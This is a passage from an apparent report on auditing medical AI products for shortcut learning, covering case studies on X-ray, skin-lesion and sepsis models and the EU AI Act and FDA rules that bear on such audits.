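The most important result for an auditor is that some shortcuts were still available in the data from Spain, where the models kept some of their performance. The difference in patients' positions appeared in both sets of data, and networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from the other source. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both sites, a model that recognises men will predict the disease better than chance at both. DeGrave and colleagues therefore attributed only a minority of the models' performance to real signs of the disease.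 They warned that an external test alone may not reveal a flawed model.

The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team eventually audited hundreds of models. They had to rebuild these from published instructions because researchers had not shared the trained models, so the results apply to a common way of building detectors and not to particular products. Their first recommendation was that every participating hospital supply both positive and negative cases. The experiment with equal pneumonia rates supports this, but suggests that the proportions should also be similar across hospitals.

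### Hip fractures and the scanner

A stratified test can catch shortcuts that two hospitals share, but as attributes are added, the groups soon become too small to score separately. An auditor can instead match cases by choosing healthy patients who resemble the sick ones in every recorded respect except the disease.

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a model to detect hip fractures. They used 17,587 X-rays from Mount Sinai, of which 572 showed a fracture, and the model reached an AUC of 0.78 on the full test set. Other models predicted each of 19 patient and hospital factors from the X-rays better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for which model of scanner was used and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the request as a priority.

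The test set contained 207 X-rays with fractures. For each of these, the team selected an X-ray without a fracture, making the match stricter each time:

| Basis for choosing the X-rays without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar hospital factors, such as scanner and department | 0.52 |

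With full matching, the model did no better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Many audits would have matched only on age and sex, and would have found almost nothing wrong.

Matching can also make a test harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Patients chosen to resemble people with broken hips are older and frailer than average, and their X-rays may be more difficult to read. That could explain part of the fall in performance, but is unlikely to explain a fall to chance. The hospital factors alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the X-ray did not improve this, which also suggests that the model relied on shortcuts.

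Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a network developed by Gale and colleagues in Adelaide, Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. The Australian network was trained on about twice as many images, with a higher share of fractures, and it used close-ups of the hip joint at much higher resolution, which removed many of the cues at the edges. It may really have learned to detect fractures. But fewer factors were recorded in the Australian data, so the matching was less thorough and could have missed a shortcut based on an unrecorded factor.

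Some of the cues in this study, such as age, are medically reasonable. But a doctor who already knows the patient's age risks counting it twice, once directly and once through the model's score. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's output with the patient's details as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. The loss was small in their data, but the doctor cannot tell how much of the score is new information.

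### Biomarkers that occur together

The same problem affects software that examines slides of tumour tissue, often to predict a biomarker without a laboratory test. A biomarker is a biological feature that helps doctors choose a treatment, such as a mutation in the BRAF gene. In some cancers, this mutation often accompanies microsatellite instability (MSI), a pattern of errors that tumours accumulate when they cannot repair their DNA properly. A model can then predict BRAF mutations by recognising MSI.

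Suppose 200 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and 100 of those 200 have a BRAF mutation, as do 40 of the other 800. A model that recognises MSI perfectly and uses no other information flags all 200 tumours with MSI.

| Tumours | With BRAF mutation | Without BRAF mutation | Right answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 140 | 860 | 860 of 1,000 | 0.80 |
| With MSI | 100 | 100 | 100 of 200 | 0.50 |
| Without MSI | 40 | 760 | 760 of 800 | 0.50 |

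The model gives the same answer for every tumour within a group, so its AUC is 0.50 in both groups. Its accuracy among tumours without MSI is still 95%, because it classifies them all as negative and most of them are. A stratified test that reported only accuracy would miss the failure.

A study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* found this pattern in leading methods. It used more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026). Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers tested models within groups such as high-grade breast cancers or tumours with microsatellite instability. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions* reports that performance often depended on related biomarkers, tumour grade or the total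 number of mutations.

The Warwick researchers also compared the models with tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess by looking at how abnormal the cells appear. For certain tasks, the models scored just over 80% and grade alone about 75%. A hospital needs to know how much the software adds to what pathologists already do, and in those cases it added about five points. An audit should include a comparison like this, which takes little effort. In the pneumonia study, ranking patients by hospital served the same purpose.

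An external test would probably not expose this shortcut, because BRAF mutations and MSI occur together for biological reasons and the link is likely to hold at other hospitals. But doctors choose treatments for individual patients, and the model would be wrong for patients who have one without the other. The researchers think such models could be useful in research, screening and decision support, but not as replacements for molecular tests.

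### Four scanners of the same model

An auditor who matches images by scanner make and model can still miss differences between individual machines. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* compared four MSOT Acuity Echo scanners used in studies of peripheral artery disease. Networks identified the individual machine with 100% accuracy because electrical noise, worn sensors and differences in the machines' membranes had left a distinct pattern in each machine's images.

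When the machine correlated with the patients' health, diagnostic networks used that pattern as a shortcut. The team designed a series of corrections that removed much of the visible pattern, but networks still identified the machines almost perfectly. They identified them better than chance even from small patches, so the traces were spread across the image, as in the NIH X-rays.

The audit record should therefore include each machine's serial number. A hospital with two identical scanners could create the shortcut on its own by using one in the vascular clinic and the other for healthy volunteers. The simplest precaution is to scan sick and healthy people on the same machines in similar proportions. The study covers one technique and four machines, so it doesn't establish how strong such traces are in ordinary X-ray or MRI equipment.

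### Subgroups that nobody labelled

A stratified test also works only if the dataset records the right attribute. Hidden stratification occurs when a system performs poorly on a group of cases despite a good average, and the data contain no label for that group. Suppose a cancer has a common form and a subtle one, and a system detects 855 of 900 common cases and 40 of 100 subtle ones. Its overall sensitivity is 89.5%, but it misses 60% of the subtle cancers. If the dataset labels both forms as "cancer", nobody can calculate the miss rate for the subtle form.

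A shortcut is often involved when a model does worse on difficult cases than on easy ones, because the easy cases may carry a cue that the difficult ones lack. For example, a model can use a chest drain as a cue for a collapsed lung, but some patients with a collapsed lung don't have a drain.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who described the problem in medical imaging in 2020, proposed several ways to look for such groups. Experts can list the subtypes in advance and label them in the test set. Reviewers can read the system's errors and look for patterns among them. Software can cluster the cases, as Achara and colleagues later did with heat maps. Experts can list only the subtypes they know, but searching the errors or clusters may reveal others if the test set contains enough examples of them.

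The main obstacle to testing within subgroups is having too few cases in each. If a system detects 8 of 10 cancers in a subgroup, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 44% to 97%, so the result is compatible with both a serious failure and near-perfect detection. Splitting 200 cancers by four scanners, two sexes and three age bands leaves about eight per group. An auditor should therefore choose a few important subgroups before the test and collect enough cases for each. Testing dozens of subgroups afterwards will almost certainly produce some alarming results by chance.

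### Fairness corrections at a new site

Developers who find that a system works less well for one group can retrain it to narrow the gap, for example by penalising features that reveal a patient's race or sex. Yang and colleagues tested whether such corrections still work at new sites in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, a 2024 *Nature Medicine* study that included six collections of chest X-rays from around the world. The corrections worked on data like the training data, but the models that were fairest there were often not the fairest at new sites, where models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer.

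That fits what Brown and colleagues found for age in X-ray models. It also means that a hospital can't rely on a developer's fairness figures and has to run the stratified test on its own patients, even if the developer has already corrected the gap elsewhere.

### Choosing the external site

Whether an external test catches a shortcut depends mostly on whether the new site shares it.

| Shortcut | External test | Stratified or matched test |
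|---|---|---|
| A marker or scanner found only at the training site | Usually catches it | Catches it if the records identify the device |
| A routine that most hospitals share, such as intensive care for asthmatics with pneumonia | Usually misses it | Catches it if the records include the routine |
| A second biomarker that accompanies the first | Usually misses it | Catches it if a laboratory has measured both |
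| A cue that is common to the sites and missing from the records | Misses it | Misses it |

An auditor is more likely to detect a shortcut at a site where the suspected link is weak or reversed. Three large teaching hospitals with similar scanners and routines may be a weaker test than one small clinic that works differently. For the cues in the last row, the auditor has to go back to the images and either cover the lungs or review the errors by hand.

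## Tests of products already on the market

Most of the models described so far came from research groups and were never on sale. Researchers have seldom tested whether a finished product relies on a particular cue. The main published tests concern a skin-cancer classifier, a program that reads chest X-rays, and a hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

### Violet ink

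Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before they remove it, so ink in a photograph, like a ruler, is a sign that somebody was worried about the mole. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested how the ink affects a classifier approved in Europe as a medical device. Its developer had trained it on more than 120,000 skin images.

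The team photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, each with and without ink. They then cropped the pictures by hand to remove the ink. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Pictures | Melanomas flagged | Benign moles flagged | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
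| Cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms. A clinic that acted on every alarm would have removed 41 more harmless moles. The ink was on the skin when the photos were taken, so the result can't be an artifact of image editing.

AUC fell much less than specificity did, because most melanomas still scored higher than most benign moles. But the ink raised the melanoma scores enough to push many benign moles over the unchanged alarm threshold. An auditor who reported only the AUC would have badly understated the problem.

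The classifier flagged 22 of the 23 melanomas when there was no ink, so it did not need ink to recognise cancer. The model in the two-hospital example, by contrast, missed sick patients who had no marker. The classifier's result is only partly reassuring because the sample of melanomas was small, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity without ink runs from 79% to 99%.

Cropping reduced the false alarms to 3, well below the 17 for pictures that never had any ink, so it must have done more than remove the ink. Cutting out hair and surrounding skin may have helped, or making the lesion larger in the frame. A fourth set of pictures, without ink but cropped in the same way, would have separated the effect of removing the ink from the other effects of cropping.

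### Scale bars

Many skin images include a scale bar, a small printed ruler that shows the lesion's size. In a follow-up, Winkler, Sies and colleagues tested bars from different manufacturers on Moleanalyzer Pro, a classifier from the German company FotoFinder. They again used pictures of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, and tested each original along with six copies that each had a different bar added by computer.

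Without a scale bar, specificity was 87.9%. Four of the six bars reduced it to between 0% and 43.9%. In the worst case, the classifier flagged all 107 benign moles and still missed at least one melanoma, since its sensitivity was at most 95.7% with any bar. Two bars also significantly lowered the AUC, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520, which is close to guessing. Winkler and colleagues recommend leaving scale bars out of images meant for such a classifier unless its developer has taken measures against the effect.

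### Shortcut or clutter?

These tests show that ink and some scale bars change the classifier's answer, but they don't prove that it learned a shortcut. For that, the cue must have predicted cancer in the development data. In the ink study, Winkler and colleagues suggest that markings may have been more common on melanomas in the training images. But those images are not public, and the evidence from other datasets is mixed. Pavlak and colleagues ranked ink among the main concerns in the HAM10000 collection, while Bissoto and colleagues found no strong correlation between ink and malignancy in theirs.

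The classifier may instead be sensitive to clutter in general. A network may give odd scores to images containing objects it rarely saw in training. It might also mistake violet ink for part of the lesion, where uneven dark colour is a warning sign of melanoma. Heat maps in the ink study linked the markings to the false alarms, but that fits both explanations.

Two of the six scale bars had no significant effect on specificity, which counts against the simplest version of the clutter explanation, that every foreign object confuses the classifier. The effect must have depended on something about the particular bars. Perhaps certain makes of camera, and so certain clinics, had supplied more of the melanomas in the training set. The thickness or position of the lines could equally have mattered. Because a computer added the bars, the pictures may also have looked unnatural in ways that ordinary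 clinic pictures do not.

FotoFinder could count the markings in its training images and retrain the network on a set where they are equally common on benign and malignant lesions. If the false alarms persisted, visual clutter would be a better explanation than a learned link between ink and malignancy. Clinics should photograph moles before marking them in either case. The answer matters more to the developer, because a learned link with ink would suggest that the model has also learned links with other habits of the same clinics.

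### The same product in Queensland

Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, tested Moleanalyzer Pro at two skin-cancer clinics in Australia. They list both studies above among earlier tests of the same device. Doctors chose 373 lesions they suspected were melanoma, photographed them and sent them for biopsy. They looked up the classifier's score only after the consultation, so it could not influence their decision.

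The classifier flagged 72 of the 114 melanomas (63.2%) and cleared 139 of the 259 other lesions (53.7%). Its AUC was 0.615 at one clinic and 0.602 at the other. Earlier results were far better. The product caught 35 of 36 melanomas in a German study and 52 of 59 in a Canadian one, according to a 2024 review by the same group, *Performance of Commercial Dermatoscopic Systems That Incorporate Artificial Intelligence*.

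The Australian test was unusually hard. An experienced doctor had already found every lesion suspicious enough to biopsy, so the test contained no plainly harmless moles. Most of the melanomas were at the earliest stage, and none had grown deeper than a millimetre. Miller and colleagues also suspect that the training images do not suit Australian patients.

A shortcut could have contributed, because a classifier that had learned cues from European clinics would probably do worse in Queensland. But the study did not test the effect of ink, scale bars or any other cue, so its results neither confirm nor weaken the earlier findings. Johnson and Johnson paid for the dermatoscope, the skin camera that contained the classifier, and the researchers declared no ties to FotoFinder.

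### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A patient with a chest drain usually has a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) that doctors have already found, so a program that relies on drains to detect the condition is least useful for undiagnosed patients, who need it most.

Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues, in *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent*, measured the effect on 6,434 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. They tested two algorithms trained on public data, including CheXNet, a well-known research model. Unlike many stratified tests, theirs varied the drains among patients with and without a collapsed lung:

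| Patients with a collapsed lung | Patients without one | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large collapse, with a drain | Without a drain | AUC up to 0.875 (CheXNet) |
| With or without a drain | With or without a drain | AUC 0.765 (CheXNet) and 0.704 |
| Without a drain | With a drain | No ability to tell them apart |

The last row is the hardest comparison, because a model that relies on drains will score the wrong patient higher. It is also realistic, since a ward can have both a patient with an undiagnosed collapsed lung and a patient whose lung has re-expanded with the drain still in place.

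A second study, *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021), gives enough detail to calculate how well a program would do by detecting only drains. Drains appeared in 74.9% of the X-rays with one collapsed lung and in 12.7% of those with none. A perfect drain detector would therefore have an AUC of about 0.81 (0.5 plus half the difference between these shares). The algorithms trained only on public data, without outlines of the collapse, reached at most 0.778.

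To try to fix the problem, experts in the same study outlined the collapsed area on the training X-rays, which directs the algorithm to that area. An early prototype was trained with outlines for 47% of the collapsed lungs, and a final one with outlines for all of them.

| Version | AUC, all one-sided collapses | AUC, collapses without a drain | AUC, collapses with a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | 0.726 | 0.601 | 0.767 |
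| Final prototype | 0.877 | 0.831 | 0.892 |

The gap between patients with and without a drain shrank from 0.166 to 0.061. The size of the collapses does not explain the gap, because about 40% were under a centimetre in both groups. The outlines may not account for all of the improvement, since the final prototype also learned from images from more hospitals, and about 3% of its training images came from the hospital that supplied the test images. Some of the researchers worked for Siemens Healthineers, which makes X-ray equipment. The algorithms were internal prototypes that hospitals could not buy.

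### A commercial program that passed

Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested Annalise CXR, a commercial program that looks for 124 findings on chest X-rays. The test set had 2,557 cases, of which 166 showed a simple pneumothorax (collapsed lung), and 65 of those patients had no drain. The AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981 overall and 0.986 when the team excluded every patient with a drain. For tension pneumothorax, a more dangerous form in which trapped air pushes the chest organs to one side, it was 0.997 overall and 0.998 without drains.

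This is good evidence that the program can find a collapsed lung without relying on a drain, because no patient in the subgroup had one. But the study did not compare undrained collapses with drained patients whose lungs were normal, which is the test that CheXNet failed. The data included well over 100 X-rays with a drain and no collapse, so the comparison was possible. Without it, we can't tell whether a drain causes false alarms.

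Nine of the eleven authors worked for the vendor, Annalise.ai, or were on secondment there, and the company funded the study. Luke Oakden-Rayner, one of the two authors without such ties, had helped draw attention to the drain problem. The test X-rays came from the same population as the training data, which Seah and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The test could therefore have missed a shortcut that held across that population.

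The researchers credit the result to the program's training, in which experts had labelled drains as a separate finding. A model that must report drains separately may well learn not to confuse them with a collapsed lung. They note that the largest fall in AUC, to 0.968, was for patients who were not upright, the only subgroup that the training labels did not cover. However, a collapsed lung is also harder to see when a patient is lying down, which could explain the fall too. To test the explanation fairly, researchers would need a second model trained on the same images without the extra labels.

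The two AUCs are not good evidence that commercial software is far better than CheXNet, because all of Rueckel's patients were lying down and many were critically ill, while most of Seah's were upright.

A newer British study compared nine programs with the CE mark, which manufacturers need to sell medical devices in the European Union. Carey (2025), in *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy*, gives the results from a conference preview. On 394 X-rays, the programs' sensitivity ranged from 54.3% to 92.5%, so the weakest missed nearly half of the collapsed lungs. This wide range is a good reason for hospitals to test programs before buying them. The preview does not mention chest drains, so it is unclear whether the weaker programs relied on them.

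### An alarm that follows the doctor

The Epic Sepsis Model is probably the most widely used product with a suspected shortcut. Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes from the hospital's records, so that staff can treat it early.

An external validation in 2021 found that Epic's sepsis model poorly distinguished patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not, and later validations found the same. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies with a combined 922,754 cases and reports an AUC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. Results differed greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction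 Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

One possible reason is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. An antibiotic order, like a chest drain, is a sign that somebody has already recognised the patient's condition. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. The model processes the order and raises the alarm at 10:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 13:00. An ordinary test would count this as a warning nearly three hours early, although the doctor already suspected sepsis before the alarm.

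A stricter test counts only the scores from before the doctor acted. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied it to both versions of the model, because Epic had released a second one in 2022. They examined 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. For each patient with sepsis, they found the first order for antibiotics, a body culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis) and ignored all later scores. These are the AUCs for the second version:

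| Health system | Scores up to the onset of sepsis | Scores up to the first such order |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The second version lost little performance on the stricter test, so it seems to detect some cases before the staff do. The first version had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 on the ordinary test, but Wong and colleagues report that it did not maintain even moderate performance on the stricter one. This difference fits the antibiotic explanation but does not prove it, because Epic also changed the type of model and allowed each hospital to tune it on local patients.

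Even the second version raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different alarms.

### What the lactate test leaves open

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, for almost six months in 2024. Staff never saw the scores, so the model could not influence their decisions. The AUC was 0.89 under the same definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used. It did not fall when the team excluded scores produced after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it dropped to 0.75 when they excluded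 scores produced after the first lactate order.

The drop may mean that the model depends on signs that appear once doctors suspect sepsis. It may also reflect a change in the patients being compared. A second measure, which depends on the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same time, as expected if the remaining patients were sicker. About two-thirds of visits in the full study were by emergency patients who went home, most of whom are easy to recognise as free of sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was also 0.75, even with later scores included. A sicker group of patients is therefore enough to produce a drop of this size.

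Both studies count a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed therefore counts as healthy, and a correct alert for that patient counts as a false alarm. This means the test partly measures agreement with doctors, even when it excludes all information the model received after they acted. In the study by Wong and colleagues, staff also saw the second version's alarms, which may have prompted some of the orders. The researchers found no change in the rate of sepsis after that version was introduced, which makes a large effect less likely. An expert review of a sample of records, including those of patients who never received antibiotics, would be a better check.

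Replacing the first version has taken years. According to Dutta and colleagues, 125 healthcare organisations still used it in May 2025, and 78 used the second. Wong and colleagues report Epic's figures for August 2025, when 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, had the second version and more than 100 organisations still had the first.

### Cars, aircraft, railways and factories

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test, changing a suspected cue and reporting the effect, of a marketed system in driving, aviation, rail or industrial inspection. The driving and factory experiments described earlier used research models. Difficulty doesn't explain the lack of tests, since a manufacturer could pass the same hundred parts under an inspection camera twice and change only the lighting or the surface beneath them. Some companies may do this privately, but unpublished tests can't help a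 buyer or a regulator.

There also appears to be no public incident report in any field that attributes an accident or injury to a learned shortcut. That is weak evidence that shortcuts do no harm, because an investigation could miss them. After a car crash, an investigator may be able to establish what the car detected and when, but finding out whether it relied on a shortcut would take an intervention test on the same software. That test requires the developer's help and some idea of what the cue might be.

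In medicine, a shortcut may never produce an event that anyone would investigate. If a clinic used the skin classifier on moles marked with ink, more biopsies would come back benign, but doctors expect benign results anyway. If a program and a radiologist both missed a collapsed lung in a patient without a drain, it would look like an ordinary oversight. A sepsis alarm that sounds after the doctor has ordered antibiotics may look like a success. Stricter reporting duties would not reveal these cases, because nobody would recognise them as incidents. Finding them requires comparing many patients with and without the cue.

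### How common are shortcuts in products?

Published tests show that ink on the skin can change the diagnosis given by a classifier with European approval. They also show that a commercial program can detect collapsed lungs without relying on chest drains, at least on X-rays like those it was trained on. Regulatory approval therefore does not rule out shortcut learning, but an auditor should not assume that every product has this problem.

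These tests cannot establish what percentage of products rely on shortcuts. Researchers probably choose products that they suspect of a weakness, while vendors have more reason to publish tests that their products passed. Each study also tested only a few possible cues, so a product that passed may still rely on others. The results therefore neither confirm nor refute Müller's conjecture that as many as half of AI systems use shortcuts.

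A real estimate of the share of products that rely on shortcuts would need a random sample, tested by people independent of the vendors. If they tested 50 products for an agreed list of cues and 10 failed, the estimate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 33%. It would be a minimum because the list could not include every cue. The testers would also have to agree on what counts as a failure. The skin classifier worked well on images without ink, so one auditor might pass it while another might fail it for the extra false alarms ink caused.

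Any estimate of the share of products with a shortcut would need regular updating, because products change between versions. The review of skin-cancer products by Miller's group lists two versions of a British program, DERM, at the same hospital. The earlier version cleared 58.8% of the lesions that were not melanoma and the later one cleared 80.9%, although on different patients. The ink and scale-bar results may also not apply to the version of Moleanalyzer Pro on sale today. The share of products with a shortcut matters less for patients than how many people those products assess, since a single model like Epic's runs in hundreds of hospitals.

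## What regulators require and what developers disclose

A skin-cancer classifier obtained European approval even though ink on the skin could more than triple its false alarms. None of the binding rules described here names shortcut learning or prescribes a test for it. Several impose broader duties on data, robustness or monitoring, and a regulator could read some of these as covering shortcuts. For medical software, this was roughly the position in October 2026:

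| Rules | Binding now | Not binding, or not yet in force | Products already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU medical device law | Clinical evaluation, outside approval for most diagnostic software, monitoring after sale | Guidance on how it fits with the AI Act | Monitoring applies |
| EU AI Act | Very little for high-risk systems | Duties on data, robustness and monitoring, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Mostly exempt until their design changes significantly |
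| US device law | Permission to sell, quality rules, injury reports | FDA guidance on AI devices (draft) and on planned model changes (final) | Quality rules and injury reports apply |
| US health civil-rights rule | Hospitals must look for a risk of discrimination in certain tools | – | Applies |
| UK device law | Approval and monitoring after sale | AI Airlock, national commission | Monitoring applies |

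### What the European AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, and most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. Diagnostic software usually qualifies because it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. The Act also lists specific high-risk uses, including triaging emergency patients. The high-risk duties do not apply yet.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which covers data, comes closest to requiring a shortcut audit. Developers will have to track where their data came from and how it was labelled and cleaned. They must examine the data for biases likely to affect health and safety or lead to discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must also suit the geographical and practical setting where the system will be used.

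The Act does not define "bias", so it is unclear whether the duty in Article 10 to examine training data for bias covers a ruler or a patch of ink. Article 10 lists harm to health and safety separately from discrimination, which suggests that bias could include more than unequal treatment of groups such as women or older patients, the meaning many people give it. A clinic that removes harmless moles because of ink harms patients of any age or sex. On this reading, a developer who never checked whether ink predicted cancer in the training images has not fully met the duty. The developer could reply that nobody had reason to suspect ink, and the Act does not list which cues to check or which methods to use. Technical standards could provide such a list, but they are late.

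Article 15 may be a better fit. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and as much resilience as possible to errors and inconsistencies in the system's surroundings. The ink test could not establish whether the classifier had learned a shortcut or was merely confused by clutter, but the distinction hardly matters under Article 15 because the extra false alarms show a lack of robustness either way.

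Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must also write technical documentation that describes the origin and main characteristics of the data, the test methods and the results, including accuracy for particular groups of patients. Regulators can demand this documentation. Hospitals have no general right to see it, but they receive the instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A developer who has measured the effect of a scale bar would therefore have to warn clinics about it, but one who has never tested for that effect may have nothing to report.

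Operators have lighter duties. A hospital must follow the developer's instructions and monitor the system. If the system appears dangerous, the hospital must stop using it and alert the developer and the authorities. A hospital that controls the input, as a clinic does when it marks moles before photographing them, must make sure the input is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. But the Act does not require a hospital to test a system on its own patients before using it. Because the monitoring follows the developer's instructions, it may also miss a cue that the developer overlooked.

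The developer must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. This could reveal a shortcut that stops working, but only if operators send back the attributes needed for a stratified test, such as which scanner took each image.

### The 2026 delay

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act before most of these duties took effect. The main reasons it gives are that the technical standards were behind schedule and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would assess products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. It also simplifies documentation for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a web edition of the official text.

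The European Union postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. It did not postpone the chapter that contains the duty to monitor systems after sale. However, that duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, so in practice the duty probably will not take effect until those rules do.

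The Omnibus also dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. That guidance may heavily influence how much detail developers collect about scanners, clinics and patients.

### Products sold before the deadline

If a developer lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the Act's high-risk duties begin, that unit and every later unit of the same type and model are exempt, as long as the design stays the same. For example, if a company first sells an X-ray program in June 2028, a hospital could buy the same program in 2035, and neither the company nor the hospital would have those duties.

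The exemption ends when the design changes significantly. The developer must then meet all the high-risk requirements, including a formal assessment of the product. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT, points out that the new regulation does not define a significant change. A recital in the original Act equates it with a "substantial modification", which is a change that the developer did not plan for in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the product's purpose. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding, and this definition fits exempt products awkwardly because they never had an initial assessment under the Act.

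A developer whose classifier reacts to ink might want to retrain it to remove this shortcut. If retraining counts as a significant change, that developer takes on the full set of duties, while a competitor who leaves the same fault alone does not. If retraining does not count, a company could replace much of what its model has learned and remain exempt.

Developers and operators of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. Many European hospitals are public, so how far the exemption applies in medicine depends partly on whether a public hospital counts as a public authority, which the clause does not specify.

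### Permission to use sensitive data

One change in the Omnibus helps auditors before 2027 or 2028. An auditor needs to know patients' ethnic origins to test whether a system works equally well for all of them, but European data protection law restricts the use of this information. The original Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to use it, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows a reference to that provision replaced by one to a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to operators and to developers of systems that are not high-risk.

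An auditor may use sensitive data only if there is no effective alternative, such as anonymised or artificial data, and must limit access and record why the sensitive data were necessary. Nobody may pass the data to other parties, so a hospital could find it hard to hire an outside auditor who doesn't work within its own systems. The data must be deleted once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An audit record should therefore keep the results for each group and not the patients' details.

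The permission does not require operators, or developers of lower-risk systems, to test. It also does not help an auditor check for shortcuts based on rulers or scanners, but information about those is rarely sensitive.

### The overlap with medical device law

Until August 2028, European patients rely mainly on the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. It requires developers to evaluate their products clinically, manage risks, ensure that software performs reliably, and keep collecting evidence after sale, while products are in use. An outside organisation, or notified body, must approve all but the lowest-risk software. But the regulation has no article on training data, so a notified body that wants to see how often rulers appear in the benign and malignant training images has to base its request on the general duties on risk and performance.

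Once the AI Act's duties begin, new AI medical devices will be subject to both the Act and medical device law. Negotiators on the Omnibus considered reducing this kind of overlap by letting an industry's own law take over. The EU did this for machinery but kept medical devices on the list of products to which the Act applies directly. Device developers can build the AI requirements into their existing risk and quality systems instead of running separate ones, and the Commission must publish guidelines on this by 1 August 2027.

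The Commission can also limit some of the Act's requirements, including those on data, documentation and accuracy, for products whose own law gives equal or better protection. It must make these decisions by 2 August 2027, and a limit must not lower the overall level of protection. Device law has nothing as specific as the examination for bias in Article 10, so that duty should be among the harder ones to limit.

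### The FDA's draft guidance

In the United States, most AI medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the developer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older product need not use AI, as long as the new one does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. An AI program can therefore reach the market by comparison with software that cannot learn shortcuts.

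The FDA's most detailed advice on the subject is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which it published as a draft on 7 January 2025 and had not finalized by October 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on a second-tier list. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency moved it up to its top priorities for the following twelve months. Even a final version would not bind developers. In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, and a developer may satisfy the law in another way.

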